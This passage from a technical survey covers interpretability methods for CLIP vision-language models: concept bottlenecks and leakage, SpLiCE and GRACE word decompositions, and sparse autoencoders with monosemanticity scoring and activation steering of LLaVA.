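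Across seven CLIP models with transformer image encoders, the area rose from 3.61 for the least accurate to 4.62 for the most accurate. Between architectures, higher accuracy did not always come with a larger area. One convolutional model had an ImageNet accuracy of 71.2% and an area of 3.19, while another with a different design had a lower accuracy, 58.4%, but a slightly larger area, 3.23. The measure is therefore not useful for comparing models of different families.

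Mutual concepts also may not explain why CLIP made a particular prediction. The text-side list depends only on the class name, so it is the same for every picture with that prediction. The image-side list comes from marked copies of the picture, whereas CLIP made its prediction from the unmarked original. A mutual concept fits both sides, but CLIP could have arrived at "bluetick coonhound" without it. Adding the image-side descriptions to CLIP's prompts raised accuracy by up to 3.75 points, but this is weak evidence that CLIP relied on their content, because Roth and colleagues obtained gains from random text as well.

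### When a score contains more than its concept

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the class that has nothing to do with the concept's meaning. Suppose horses and zebras both have manes, but a trained bottleneck gives horses a score of about 0.85 for "mane" and zebras about 0.95. With a large enough weight, the linear layer can use this difference to tell the two animals apart, but a person reading the explanation sees only that the animal has a mane.

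Leakage can show up when a user sets a concept score by hand. If the image shows a horse and the user correctly sets "mane" to 1.0, the prediction moves towards "zebra". Leakage also shows when concepts that should be irrelevant to a task still predict the class. Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe a related symptom in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. Bottlenecks still produced scores for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it, so the scores must have come from elsewhere in the image.

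One cause of leakage is an incomplete concept list, which leaves some useful information without a matching concept. Another is joint training, in which errors in the class prediction also adjust the concept scores. Training the scores first and then freezing them reduces leakage, according to Knab and colleagues. Training the two parts independently usually works even better, but it may require concept labels for both.

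The random-string control by Gare and colleagues suggests that bottlenecks built directly on CLIP similarities can leak even though their scores are not trained.

The surveys disagree about whether rounding the scores to yes or no reduces leakage. Sinha and Zhang report that binary scores leak more than continuous ones, while Knab and colleagues report that they leak less. The second claim is easier to understand, since a binary score holds at most one bit and rounding removes the difference between, say, 0.85 and 0.95. But a hundred binary scores can together encode a class, so rounding does not necessarily prevent leakage.

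Some designs use a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't capture, either extra unnamed concepts or a direct path from image to class. This makes the named concepts less likely to encode that information, but leaves part of each decision unexplained. Other methods model each concept as a probability distribution or add a training penalty on surplus information. There is no standard test for comparing these approaches.

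### The quality of concept labels from foundation models

Debole and colleagues measured what happens when a foundation model, meaning a large pretrained model that people reuse for many tasks, takes over the labelling. They gave every bottleneck the same concept list, one for which human labels existed. The datasets were Shapes3D (computer-generated objects, 42 concepts, the task being to detect a red pill), CelebA (celebrity faces, 39 concepts, the task being to predict gender) and CUB. They first compared the models' labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The table gives precision, then recall, in a version averaged over positive and negative labels and over concepts:

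| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

LLaVA-Phi3 is a small generative vision-language model. The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising, since its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial images differ too much from the training data. The prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 included a class name, so some of its correct answers on birds may reflect what it had learned about the species rather than what the picture shows.

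They then trained bottlenecks on these labels and measured leakage. For this they order the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one classifier on the first $\ell$ true concept labels and another on the first $\ell$ predicted scores, and compare their F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall:

$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\!\left(F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\right)$$

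$Z$ scales the maximum to 1. If predicted scores perform better than the true concepts, they must contain information besides the concepts. A second measure, disentanglement, is 1 when each score depends on a single true concept and 0 when it depends equally on all of them. Concept accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score ranks images with the concept above images without it.

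| Dataset | Source of labels | Class F1 | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
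| CUB | people | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Although its concept scores were mostly wrong, the label-free bottleneck found the red pill almost as reliably as the one trained on human labels. On CelebA, it was the better classifier. Class accuracy alone would have made these models look successful.

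The concept accuracy column is safer for comparing bottlenecks than as an absolute measure. Guessing would normally give 0.5, and values far below that mean that the scores rank images in reverse, which would be odd for CLIP. Low leakage values also need care, because leakage counts only an advantage over the true concepts, so a poor classifier gets a low value. The 0.06 for VLG-CBM on Shapes3D comes from a model that could hardly do the task, and the 0.01 on CUB occurs alongside badly entangled scores.

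Human labels did not prevent leakage either, with a score of 0.41 on CelebA. The study's abstract states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but across the 75 trained models the rank correlation between concept accuracy and disentanglement was 0.86. Class accuracy is the misleading figure because more accurate classifiers tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.64.

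Grounding DINO's good labels on CUB produced good concepts, so the approach can work when the labelling model labels the subject accurately. Debole and colleagues did not test larger models, which might label better but would need more compute. They suggest using the labelling model's confidence during training and having people label the concepts it labels poorly. Finding those concepts requires some human labels, though far fewer than the thousands of fully labelled images that the first bottlenecks needed.

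## Rewriting an embedding as a short weighted list of words

SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings) explains an embedding by finding a few words whose vectors add up to it, whereas a concept bottleneck explains a classification. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) apply the method to CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. It needs no training, labels or list of classes.

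### Scoring and decomposing

Adding up to an embedding is a different requirement from resembling it. Take a space with only two dimensions, three words with invented vectors, and an image at $z=(0.9,\ 0.436)$:

| Word | Vector | Score (cosine with $z$) | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse ($a$) | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| striped ($b$) | (0, 1) | 0.44 | 0 |
| zebra ($c$) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

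All three words score positively, but $0.73c+0.32a$ rebuilds the image embedding without using "striped". The sum $0.90a+0.44b$ would rebuild it equally well, but SpLiCE selects the first sum because its weights total 1.05 instead of 1.34.

So "striped" can get a weight of zero even when the animal has stripes, because the vector for "zebra" already points partly in the "striped" direction and leaves nothing for the adjective to add. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern in real decompositions, where nouns dominated on every dataset they examined. They suggest that "lemon" is a shorter way to encode "yellow" and "fruit". The score is therefore better for checking whether a picture shows stripes, while the decomposition is better for summarizing the picture without repetition.

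### How SpLiCE computes the list

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs used to train many CLIP models. Bhalla and colleagues filter out unsafe material and prune the list until no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop a two-word phrase if its embedding is that close to the average of its two words. They then keep the 10,000 most common remaining single words and the 5,000 most common remaining two-word phrases, such as "birthday party". *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE, which keeps this list fixed, with methods that learn their dictionary.

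SpLiCE then centres the embeddings, the usual remedy for the modality gap: it subtracts an image average $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from the image and a word average $\mu_{\text{con}}$ from each word, and scales every result back to length 1. The image average comes from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. Before centring, two COCO images had an average cosine of about 0.3, as did two captions, while an image and a caption averaged about 0. After centring, all three averages were 0. Leaving the step out worsened every measure that Bhalla and colleagues tried, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* still centres both sides in 2026. (Deleting atoms from a learned dictionary is another way to narrow the gap.)

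Centring could remove content along with the offset. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image average and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words describe web photographs in general, so little content seems to be lost. But the average depends on which images are used, so centring a set of zebra photographs on their own mean would subtract much of "zebra" from each one.

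With the centred word vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$ and the centred image as $z$, the ideal problem is

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|w\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\cos(z,Cw)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. Solving it exactly could mean trying every combination of words, and there are about $10^{35}$ ways to choose ten words from 15,000. SpLiCE therefore solves a convex problem, one with no false minima for a solver to get stuck in:

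$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights, and a larger $\lambda$ makes more of them exactly zero. Setting $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3 gave lists of 5 to 20 words on most datasets. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain nonzero. In the example above, $\lambda=0.2$ gives weights of 0.62 for "zebra" and 0.21 for "horse", but the direction of the weighted sum hardly changes. "Horse" drops out of the list once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.57.

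The weights can't be negative because a statement such as "minus 0.2 tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't place words with opposite meanings in opposite directions. After centring, pairs of antonyms had an average cosine of 0.14, and pairs of a word and its "not" form had 0.61, whereas true opposites would have −1. Negative weights brought the rebuilt vector slightly closer to the original but made the words fit human captions less well. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, also found a drop in agreement, from 0.655 to 0.635.

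To return to a CLIP vector, SpLiCE scales $Cw$ to length 1, adds $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and scales again. The result can replace the original embedding in a classifier or a search engine, so the method can be tested. Even with perfect weights, the reconstruction is not exact, because centring and then scaling discards the embedding's distance from the mean, as Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) point out in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*. Two embeddings that lie in the same direction from the mean but at different distances are reconstructed as the same vector.

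### When a short list can exist

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which a sparse decomposition into words is guaranteed to exist:

1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts.
2. CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores everything else, such as camera orientation and lighting in images or the choice between synonyms in text.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so that the vector for a combination is the weighted sum of the vectors for its parts.
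4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same concepts.

Their proof also uses a fifth assumption, that the embedding of a single word equals the text-side vector of the concept it names. An ambiguous word such as "boxer" would violate it. They don't claim that these assumptions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth, so they centre the embeddings.

They consider linearity the most critical assumption and tested it by pasting two images into opposite corners of a blank image. They embedded the two images as $z_a$ and $z_b$, embedded the composite, and looked for the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that bring $w_az_a+w_bz_b$ closest to the composite's embedding. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average of the two embeddings. For two captions joined into one text, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47.

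The fit is less impressive than the weights. The rebuilt composite had a cosine of 0.76 with the true one for images and 0.88 for text. The image fit leaves 42% of the squared length unexplained ($1-0.76^2$), but it is still well above what unrelated pictures would give. Three embeddings with pairwise cosines of 0.3, for example, would yield a fit of about 0.37, with weights of 0.23. CLIP is therefore roughly additive for two separate pictures on one canvas. This check doesn't address the harder question of whether "striped" and "horse" add up in the same way within a single animal.

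### What the words leave out

Bhalla and colleagues recommend lists of roughly 10 to 30 words. With 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy on four datasets changed as follows:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (objects) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet when it used 512 words, which is also the number of dimensions in the embedding, but a list that long is impractical to read.

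The word lists do much worse on cosine similarity to the original embedding. When the lists were short enough to read, real words often rebuilt the image vector no better than 15,000 random directions did, although they preserved accuracy far better. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes "noise" as well as the meaning of an image, which violates their second condition, and that the words do not capture this non-semantic part.

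The control with random directions shows that the words matter, but the remainder, or residual, may still carry meaning. Zero-shot accuracy depends only on what separates the listed classes, and common class names such as "camel" are presumably already in the vocabulary. If the solver picks "camel", the rebuilt vector will match the prompt "a photo of a camel" even if every other detail is lost. Many ImageNet classes are animals that one or two common words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy on ImageNet significantly, so the residual had included information about which animal was shown.

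The decompositions also make the distinction between semantic and non-semantic less clear. One picture's list included "macro shot" and another's included "blackandwhite bw". Perspective and lighting are non-semantic under the second condition, but CLIP encodes them and words express them.

Caption retrieval results are stronger evidence that the residual contains information captions can express. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) ran SpLiCE as a baseline for their own method. On COCO, CLIP's original embedding ranked a correct caption first for 51.9% of images, compared with 32.3% for the SpLiCE version, which leaves out the residual. If the residual were unrelated to anything captions can express, removing it would have changed the ranking little.

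Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, interpret the residual as lost information and argue mathematically that a fixed vocabulary produces such errors when it does not match the concepts in the data. This interpretation fits the ImageNet and COCO results better than treating the residual as noise, though some of it may well be noise, and some may come from differences between image and text embeddings that centring doesn't remove. Training a classifier on the residual alone to see whether it beats guessing would be a more direct test, but Bhalla and colleagues do not report one.

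### Auditing a dataset and editing embeddings

An incomplete description can still be useful. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed every picture in the "woman" and "man" classes of CIFAR-100 and added up each concept's weights. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for women. For men, the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. The advantage over testing a concept chosen by an analyst is that nobody had to suspect swimwear in advance.

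The audit required looking at the pictures, because the list alone doesn't reveal whether a word reflects the dataset's contents or CLIP's associations. "Lilac flowers" came up for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation pictures did contain purple flowers. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for the class "kimono", but every picture showed a real person, so the word may reflect what CLIP associates with kimonos.

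The weights can also be used to edit an embedding. On CelebA, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and rebuilt the embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for glasses and from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. With a trained linear classifier, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender. The edit was fairly selective, but judging how complete it was requires knowing what share of people in the test set wore glasses. If half did, a zero-shot accuracy of 0.69 means that other words still carried some of the information.

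A second edit aimed to make a classifier rely less on image backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear over water, so a classifier that learns the background fails when they appear on land. Removing "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest", "forest" and all phrases containing "forest" raised accuracy on water birds over land from 0.48 to 0.60 and lowered it on land birds by one point. Both experiments edited the SpLiCE output that the classifier took as input and left CLIP's encoder unchanged.

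### GRACE: learning one decomposition for all images

SpLiCE fits its word weights separately for each image. Peirone and colleagues object that this ignores how images relate to one another, so similar images may receive different words, and that it may encourage shortcuts. They also argue against trying to reconstruct an image vector exactly from word vectors, because image and text embeddings have different geometries. Their method, GRACE, trains one mapping on a large dataset and applies it to new images.

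GRACE starts from scores. It computes the cosine $\alpha_j$ between the image and each word, and a small network computes a number between 0 and 1 for each word from the image embedding. Multiplying the two lets the network turn down redundant synonyms. A softmax converts the products into weights $w$ that sum to 1, and the rebuilt vector is

$$\tilde z=QCw$$

The matrix $Q$ is orthogonal, meaning that it turns all the word vectors together and preserves the angles between them. For a batch of images, with all vectors at length 1, training minimises

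$$-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}+\sum_{i,k}\left(\tilde z_i\cdot\tilde z_k-z_i\cdot z_k\right)^2$$

The first part reuses CLIP's multiple-choice task, but matches each rebuilt vector to its own original from the batch. The second part, called isometry, requires any two rebuilt image vectors to be as similar as their originals. Two further terms favour short lists and similar weights for images of the same category. The category term uses ImageNet's class labels, so GRACE needs class labels for images, though not concept labels, and a weight may partly reflect the class rather than the picture.

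Peirone and colleagues compared both methods on images with CLIP and on videos with a newer dual encoder:

| Test | Original embedding | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.9% | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, same prediction as CLIP | | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| Food, same prediction as CLIP | | 51.8% | 66.8% |
| Flowers, same prediction as CLIP | | 26.1% | 41.8% |
| COCO, correct caption ranked first | 51.9% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
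| EgoMCQ, right clip out of five different videos | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Charades-Ego, action recognition (mean average precision) | 31.3% | 26.9% | 26.0% |

GRACE stays closer to the original than SpLiCE on most of these tests, but it still changes four in ten predictions on ImageNet and more than half on flowers, so it explains those predictions poorly.

ConVisBench contains human ratings of how similar two videos are in aspects such as location and main action. Similarities computed from GRACE's weights had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with these ratings, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.52 for the original encoder, which compared each video with the other's caption. When similarities were computed from the rebuilt vectors instead, SpLiCE scored higher than GRACE (0.45 versus 0.42), so the claim that GRACE matches human judgement better holds only for its word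 lists.

The choice of $Q$ involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human ratings. With a smaller vocabulary, fixing the word vectors gave a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings and 75.9% accuracy on the five-clip test. An unrestricted matrix raised accuracy to 81.3% but lowered the correlation to 0.48. The orthogonal version had a correlation of 0.51 and 81.4% accuracy. EZPC's $\lambda$ controls the same trade-off.

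Peirone and colleagues also deleted the top word from a video's list and compared the result with a similar video. SpLiCE's similarity score dropped considerably, while GRACE's barely changed. They interpret this as robustness because the videos still had the same location and main subject, but it could also mean that GRACE's top word explains little on its own. They do not claim that GRACE's words cause the model's behaviour, and they leave the part of the embedding that no word expresses to future work.

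### How failure shows

On ImageNet, GRACE lists "casio g" among the top concepts for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes, probably because its vocabulary has no closer phrase for a device with a display. Its strongest concept for rickshaws is "tokyo". On flowers, replacing words from ImageNet captions with words from LAION captions reduced agreement with CLIP from 41.8% to 31.9%, although Peirone and colleagues call GRACE robust to the choice of vocabulary.

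Kamiya and colleagues applied SpLiCE to text prompts before and after prompt learning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with trained vectors that need not correspond to any words. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" ranked high before training, and "defend" and "baseman" ranked high afterwards. Yet the trained prompts classified satellite images 60 points more accurately, which strongly suggests that the problem is SpLiCE's vocabulary and not the embedding. Kamiya and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary has too few satellite terms.

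SpLiCE can split weight between near-synonyms. For a bowl of fruit, Yu and colleagues show it giving 0.170 to "fruits" and 0.058 to "fruit", followed by "vitamin", "platter", "diet" and "produce". The split is largely arbitrary, because moving weight from one word to the other barely changes the reconstruction or the penalty. A small change in the image can therefore reorder the list even when its content stays the same. Kamiya and colleagues found that, on average, only 1.6 of the top ten words remained after prompt learning, but they caution that part of this turnover may come from words replacing one another in the fit.

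Adding up the weights of related words before comparing two lists reduces the problem. GRACE's gate also helps. The 25 strongest words for a class came from 16 groups of related words with the gate and from 9 without it. The opposite fault is that words chosen only to reduce the error may be unrelated to one another. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) addresses this by rewarding coherence as each word is added. That makes lists easier to read but could hide a real mixture, such as a zebra beside a swimming pool.

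A short list of words can leave much of an embedding unexplained. If the best weighted sum of words has cosine $r$ with the centred embedding, the unexplained share of the squared length is $1-r^2$, which is 75% at a cosine of 0.5 and 4% at 0.98. Kamiya and colleagues reached 0.98 on text embeddings, where there is no modality gap, but needed about 450 words for each prompt. They displayed ten of those words and note that they did not measure how well those ten reconstruct the prompt. It is more useful to report the cosine for the displayed words, because the full fit can be close to perfect while most of it comes from words the reader never sees.

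## Finding components inside the model and naming them with text

SpLiCE and most concept bottlenecks start from a list of words. An analyst can instead find a component inside the model first, then look for a name for it. A poor vocabulary may lead to a bad name, but the analyst can still study the component through the images that activate it.

Neurons are the obvious candidates for components, since each is a single number that the network computes for every input, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes a neuron in CLIP that activates for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. If that is right, the useful components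 are directions in embedding space rather than single neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions by copying its input. An encoder converts an embedding $v$ into a list of activations $a_1,\dots,a_\omega$, usually many more than $v$ has numbers. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$a=\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\right),\qquad \hat v=b+\sum_{j=1}^{\omega}a_j\,p_j$$

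Each vector $p_j$ is an atom, and $b$ is a learned offset. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Without this restriction, an SAE with so many atoms could reconstruct every embedding perfectly from meaningless directions.

Training needs only embeddings, without labels or words. It minimises

$$\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss and the second penalises the total activation, as in SpLiCE. In this simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Unlike SpLiCE, the SAE learns its dictionary, and after training it encodes a new image with one matrix multiplication instead of solving an optimisation problem.

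Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a Top-K rule, which keeps the $K$ largest activations for each embedding and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With $K=20$ and 4,096 embeddings, it keeps the 81,920 largest activations in the batch, so an image of a crowded street can use more atoms than an image of a white wall. After training, a fixed threshold for each atom replaces the batch limit, so the result for one image doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

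Matching pursuit chooses atoms one at a time. It takes the atom that best matches the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and compares all atoms with what is left. Take the embedding $v=(0.5,\ 1.0)$, an offset of zero and four invented atoms, and suppose that the encoder's weights equal the atoms:

| Atom | Direction | Match with $v$ | Top-K, $K=2$ | Matching pursuit, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
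| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rebuilt vector | | | (0.66, 1.88) | (0.5, 1.0) |

Top-K keeps B and C, which point in similar directions, and counts their common part twice. Matching pursuit also takes C first, but this leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which matches D better than B, and adding $0.2D$ completes the embedding. Training reduces Top-K's double counting because the encoder's weights don't have to equal the atoms. For example, activations of 0.33 for B and 0.83 for C would also rebuild $v$ exactly. Matching pursuit handles overlapping atoms without this correction, but it needs one pass per atom.

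An atom that is never among the top $K$ contributes to no reconstruction, so training has no error signal to improve it. Such dead atoms take up space in the dictionary without describing anything. Pach and colleagues found few of them in one SAE with 12,288 atoms, where only 10 atoms activated for fewer than 16 training images. The atoms also rarely duplicated each other. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs shared any of the 16 images that activate them most strongly.

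Matryoshka SAEs also put the atoms in order. In the version Pach and colleagues used, the first 6% of atoms have to rebuild the embedding as well as they can on their own, then the first 19%, then the first 44%, and finally all of them. This encourages early atoms to represent broad concepts and later ones to add detail. The tendency was slight on photographs of plant and animal species. For the images that activated an atom most strongly, the nearest common ancestor in the biological taxonomy was at an average depth of 2.9 for the second group of atoms and 4.1 for the last. The first group, which had only three atoms, didn't fit the pattern, with an average depth of 3.3.

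### Naming an atom by its direction or by its images

Because an atom is a vector in CLIP's embedding space, it can be compared directly with words. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of three million captioned web images, without using the captions. They then gave each atom the word with the most similar text embedding from a list $\mathcal V$ of 20,000 common English words:

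$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{w\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\bigl(p_j,\ T(w)\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the text encoder. The atoms they display include "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", the last of which activates for sleeping animals of different species. Rao and colleagues call this agreement surprising, since no text entered the training of the SAE.

The alternative is to describe what the images that activate an atom most have in common. This can give a different name because it depends on the SAE's encoder, which determines which images activate the atom, while the other method uses the decoder vector $p_j$, which determines what the atom adds to the reconstruction. Training doesn't force the encoder and decoder to correspond to the same English word.

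The vocabulary causes some of the disagreements. Two atoms both got the name "bridge", although one activated for arch bridges and the other for suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each atom got the right one. When they removed "bridge", the atoms were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities that have a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A reader who saw only "lisbon" would conclude that CLIP had recognised a city. Another atom, named "toaster", contributed to the class "junkyard", apparently because of a corroded metal surface.

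A low cosine similarity between an atom and its name is a useful warning that the atom may not represent a clear concept. Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that most strongly activated an atom showed one recognisable concept, and whether the name described it. Atoms far from every word in the vocabulary had less consistent images, so some of them may have no concept to name, rather than one the vocabulary lacks. People rated atoms as more consistent than CLIP's own neurons and, in general, better named.

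An SAE may not be the best tool for a concept that already has a name. On a dataset of scenes with labelled attributes, the images that the atoms selected overlapped with the labelled images by 18.3% (the share of images in either set that were in both). Searching with CLIP for the attribute's name gave 22.0%.

Rao and colleagues also used the atoms as a concept bottleneck, with the same atoms for every dataset. A linear classifier trained on the activations reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 55.1% on the Places365 scenes, compared with 80.2% and 55.1% for a classifier trained on the original embeddings. These accuracies don't measure how well the names fit the atoms, because the classifier uses only the activations.

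An experiment by Rao and colleagues on Waterbirds comes closer to testing what the atoms mean. In the version they used, all training pictures show land birds on land or water birds over water. They limited the classifier to five atoms per class, then kept only those related to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds over water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. When they removed the bird atoms and kept the others, both figures fell below 29%, well under the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, as one would expect if the remaining atoms represent the background.

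### How consistent the images of an atom are

Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score to replace visual inspection of thousands of atoms. A component is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. The score asks how similar the images are that activate it, giving more weight to strong activations. For component $k$, let $\tilde a_n^k$ be its activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest value over all images is 0 and the highest is 1. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Then

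$$\mathrm{MS}^k=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n^k\,\tilde a_m^k\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n^k\,\tilde a_m^k}$$

Suppose two parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and a ruler has a similarity of 0 to both. Rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 for the parrots and 0 for the ruler give a score of 0.9. If the ruler's activation is 0.6 and some fourth image has the 0, the score drops to 0.38. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but scores near 1 would then be practically impossible.)

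They applied the score to the last layer of a large CLIP model and to Matryoshka SAEs of several sizes with $K=20$. The last column gives the share of the variance in the embeddings that the SAE reproduces:

| Components | Average score | Best score | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| As many atoms as neurons | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
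| 16 times as many | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

The best scores overstate the improvement for a typical atom. Pach and colleagues also asked 71 people which of two components had the more uniform top images, in 1,000 questions. People chose the higher-scoring component 56% of the time when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and more than 93% of the time when they were at least 0.8 apart. The average atom scores between 0.1 and 0.25 above the average neuron, and at differences of that size people chose the higher-scoring component about 67% to 70% of the time.

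The score may also underrate ordinary neurons. A neuron in the original model is rarely at its lowest value, so after rescaling nearly every image gets a moderate weight, and the score approaches the average similarity of two random images. That would explain why the best and worst neurons both score 0.01. An atom that activates for only two near-identical images gets a score close to 1, which may be how the widest SAE reached 1.00. Neurons still scored lower than atoms when Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model, but the averages were fairly close, at 0.48 for neurons and 0.54 to 0.62 for atoms.

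Using fewer atoms per image raises the score, meaning the atoms are clearer, but worsens the reconstruction. With $K=1$, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE reproduced only 31.3% of the variance in the embeddings. With $K=50$, the average score fell to 0.07 and the SAE reproduced 74.9%.

### Steering a generative model through its image encoder

LLaVA, a generative vision-language model, uses a CLIP image encoder, so an SAE trained on that encoder's patch vectors can also be used to change what LLaVA writes. Pach and colleagues inserted such an SAE between the encoder and the language model. For every patch, they set the activation of one atom to a chosen value $\alpha$, left the other activations unchanged and passed the decoded vectors on. They did not modify the language model or the prompt.

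Given a white image and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA at first wrote one that mentioned the colour white. As the activation of an atom for pencils increased, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Negative activations had the opposite effect. Given a picture of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

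To test more atoms, they asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word and measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activate the atom. For comparison, correct pairs of images and class names average 0.283, and random pairs 0.185. When they tested the first 1,000 atoms on a white image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259, which is about three quarters of the way from the random average to the correct one. Steering with ten atoms on 1,000 photographs raised it from 0.211 to 0.263.

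These results link the atom's top images, which are found with the SAE's encoder, to the effect of its decoder vector. But they come from using an activation of 100 on every patch, which may be far outside the normal range. They also don't establish whether LLaVA relies on the pencil atom when it describes an ordinary photograph of pencils.

### CFM: located atoms in a hierarchy

An SAE trained on whole-image embeddings can detect a cow and a field but can't locate either one. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026) trains a Matryoshka SAE on the patch vectors of a CLIP model, with 8,192 atoms in total and about 12 used per patch. Each atom's activations across the patches form a heatmap. Because CLIP's patch vectors are noisy, CFM first averages each one with the vectors of similar patches, using DINO, an image encoder trained without text or labels, to measure similarity.

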